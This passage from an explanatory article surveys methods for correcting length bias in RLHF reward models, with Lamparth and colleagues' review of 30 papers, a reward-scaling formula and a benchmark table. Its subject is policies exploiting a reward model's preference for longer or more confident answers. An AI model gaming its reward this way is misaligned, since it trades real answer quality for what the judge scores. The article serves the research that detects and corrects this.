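Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published papers on correcting reward biases and found no clean success. In five, answers got worse in at least one setting, though for two of these, including Fein and colleagues' own paper, the evidence comes from the new tests. Another twelve reported better answers from the trained model but didn't track enough other features to rule out a side effect. These include the papers on Zhao and colleagues' fitted curve and the two-headed reward model ODIN. The other thirteen didn't measure or isolate the correction's effect on the trained model's answers. None of the 30 measured the trained model's confidence, although a length penalty is likely to change it.

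A paper can report a higher win rate and still fail this strict standard, because the judge may have missed a loss that another test would reveal, as multiple-choice accuracy did in the penalty experiment. So the survey doesn't show that the twelve corrections failed.

To show that a correction works, Lamparth and colleagues want its developers to:

- use the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, and examine the answers that result;
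- report changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user, as well as in correctness;
- report how much the correction changed the spread of the rewards;
- repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.

Even then, they say, a developer can claim only that the bias didn't move to any of the measured features. Their demonstration used one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it doesn't meet the last item.

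Most of this takes little compute, since a program can count tokens and the team ran its training on a single rented GPU. Checking correctness is harder because, although trivia questions come with answers, developers need reward models most for open-ended questions, where someone has to judge carefully whether the answers got better. A developer who skipped that judging when buying labels will have to do some of it to find out whether the correction helped.

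### Corrections that seem to work

Two other papers make it look less likely that shortening answers has to do harm. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used. They argue that subtracting a penalty is the mistake, since a policy can then gain by being brief however bad its answer is. In their tests, subtracting a penalty lowered performance at every strength they tried. They scale the reward instead:

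$$R' = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

*R* runs from 0 to 1, ℓ is the answer's length, and ℓ̄ is the average length of the answers to that prompt. With α at 0.33, their setting, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and an answer twice that long keeps 60%. Cutting an answer from twice the average length to the average raises its reward from 0.54 to 0.68 if the answer is good (*R* = 0.9), but by only 0.015 if it is bad (*R* = 0.1).

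Ordinary training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ArenaHard score from 77.2 to 90.6 and doubled the average length of its answers from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With the scaled reward, it scored 92.8 and its answers averaged 1,178 tokens. Most of what the judge valued evidently didn't depend on the extra length.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, corrected the reward model itself, training it so that its internal activity reveals as little as possible about which of two answers is longer. They compared it with several alternatives on two starting models, including a plain penalty of 0.001 per token:

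| Starting model | Test | Skywork's reward model | Length penalty | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Multiple choice | 72.3% | 65.1% | 72.6% |
| | School maths | 84.6% | 76.0% | 84.8% |
| | Trivia | 49.0% | 47.2% | 55.9% |
| OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B | Multiple choice | 52.4% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| | School maths | 78.2% | 77.2% | 79.1% |
| | Trivia | 52.9% | 48.3% | 52.5% |

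On the first starting model, the corrected reward model gave the best trivia score of the three and shorter answers than the baseline (679 tokens against 754). In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, shorter answers came with worse trivia scores.

The plain penalty did more harm, but the kind of harm depended on the starting model. With Llama 3.1, it lowered multiple-choice and maths scores by seven to nine points and hardly affected trivia. With the other model, it lowered trivia scores by almost five points and lowered the others little or not at all. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, but they fit the argument that the same correction can have different effects on different starting models.

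Neither of these papers reports how confident its trained models became, so either method could still have had the side effect that Lamparth and colleagues found. Checking would take the same 1,000 trivia questions and a language model to mark the answers. At less than a cent per answer, that would cost under $10 for each trained model.
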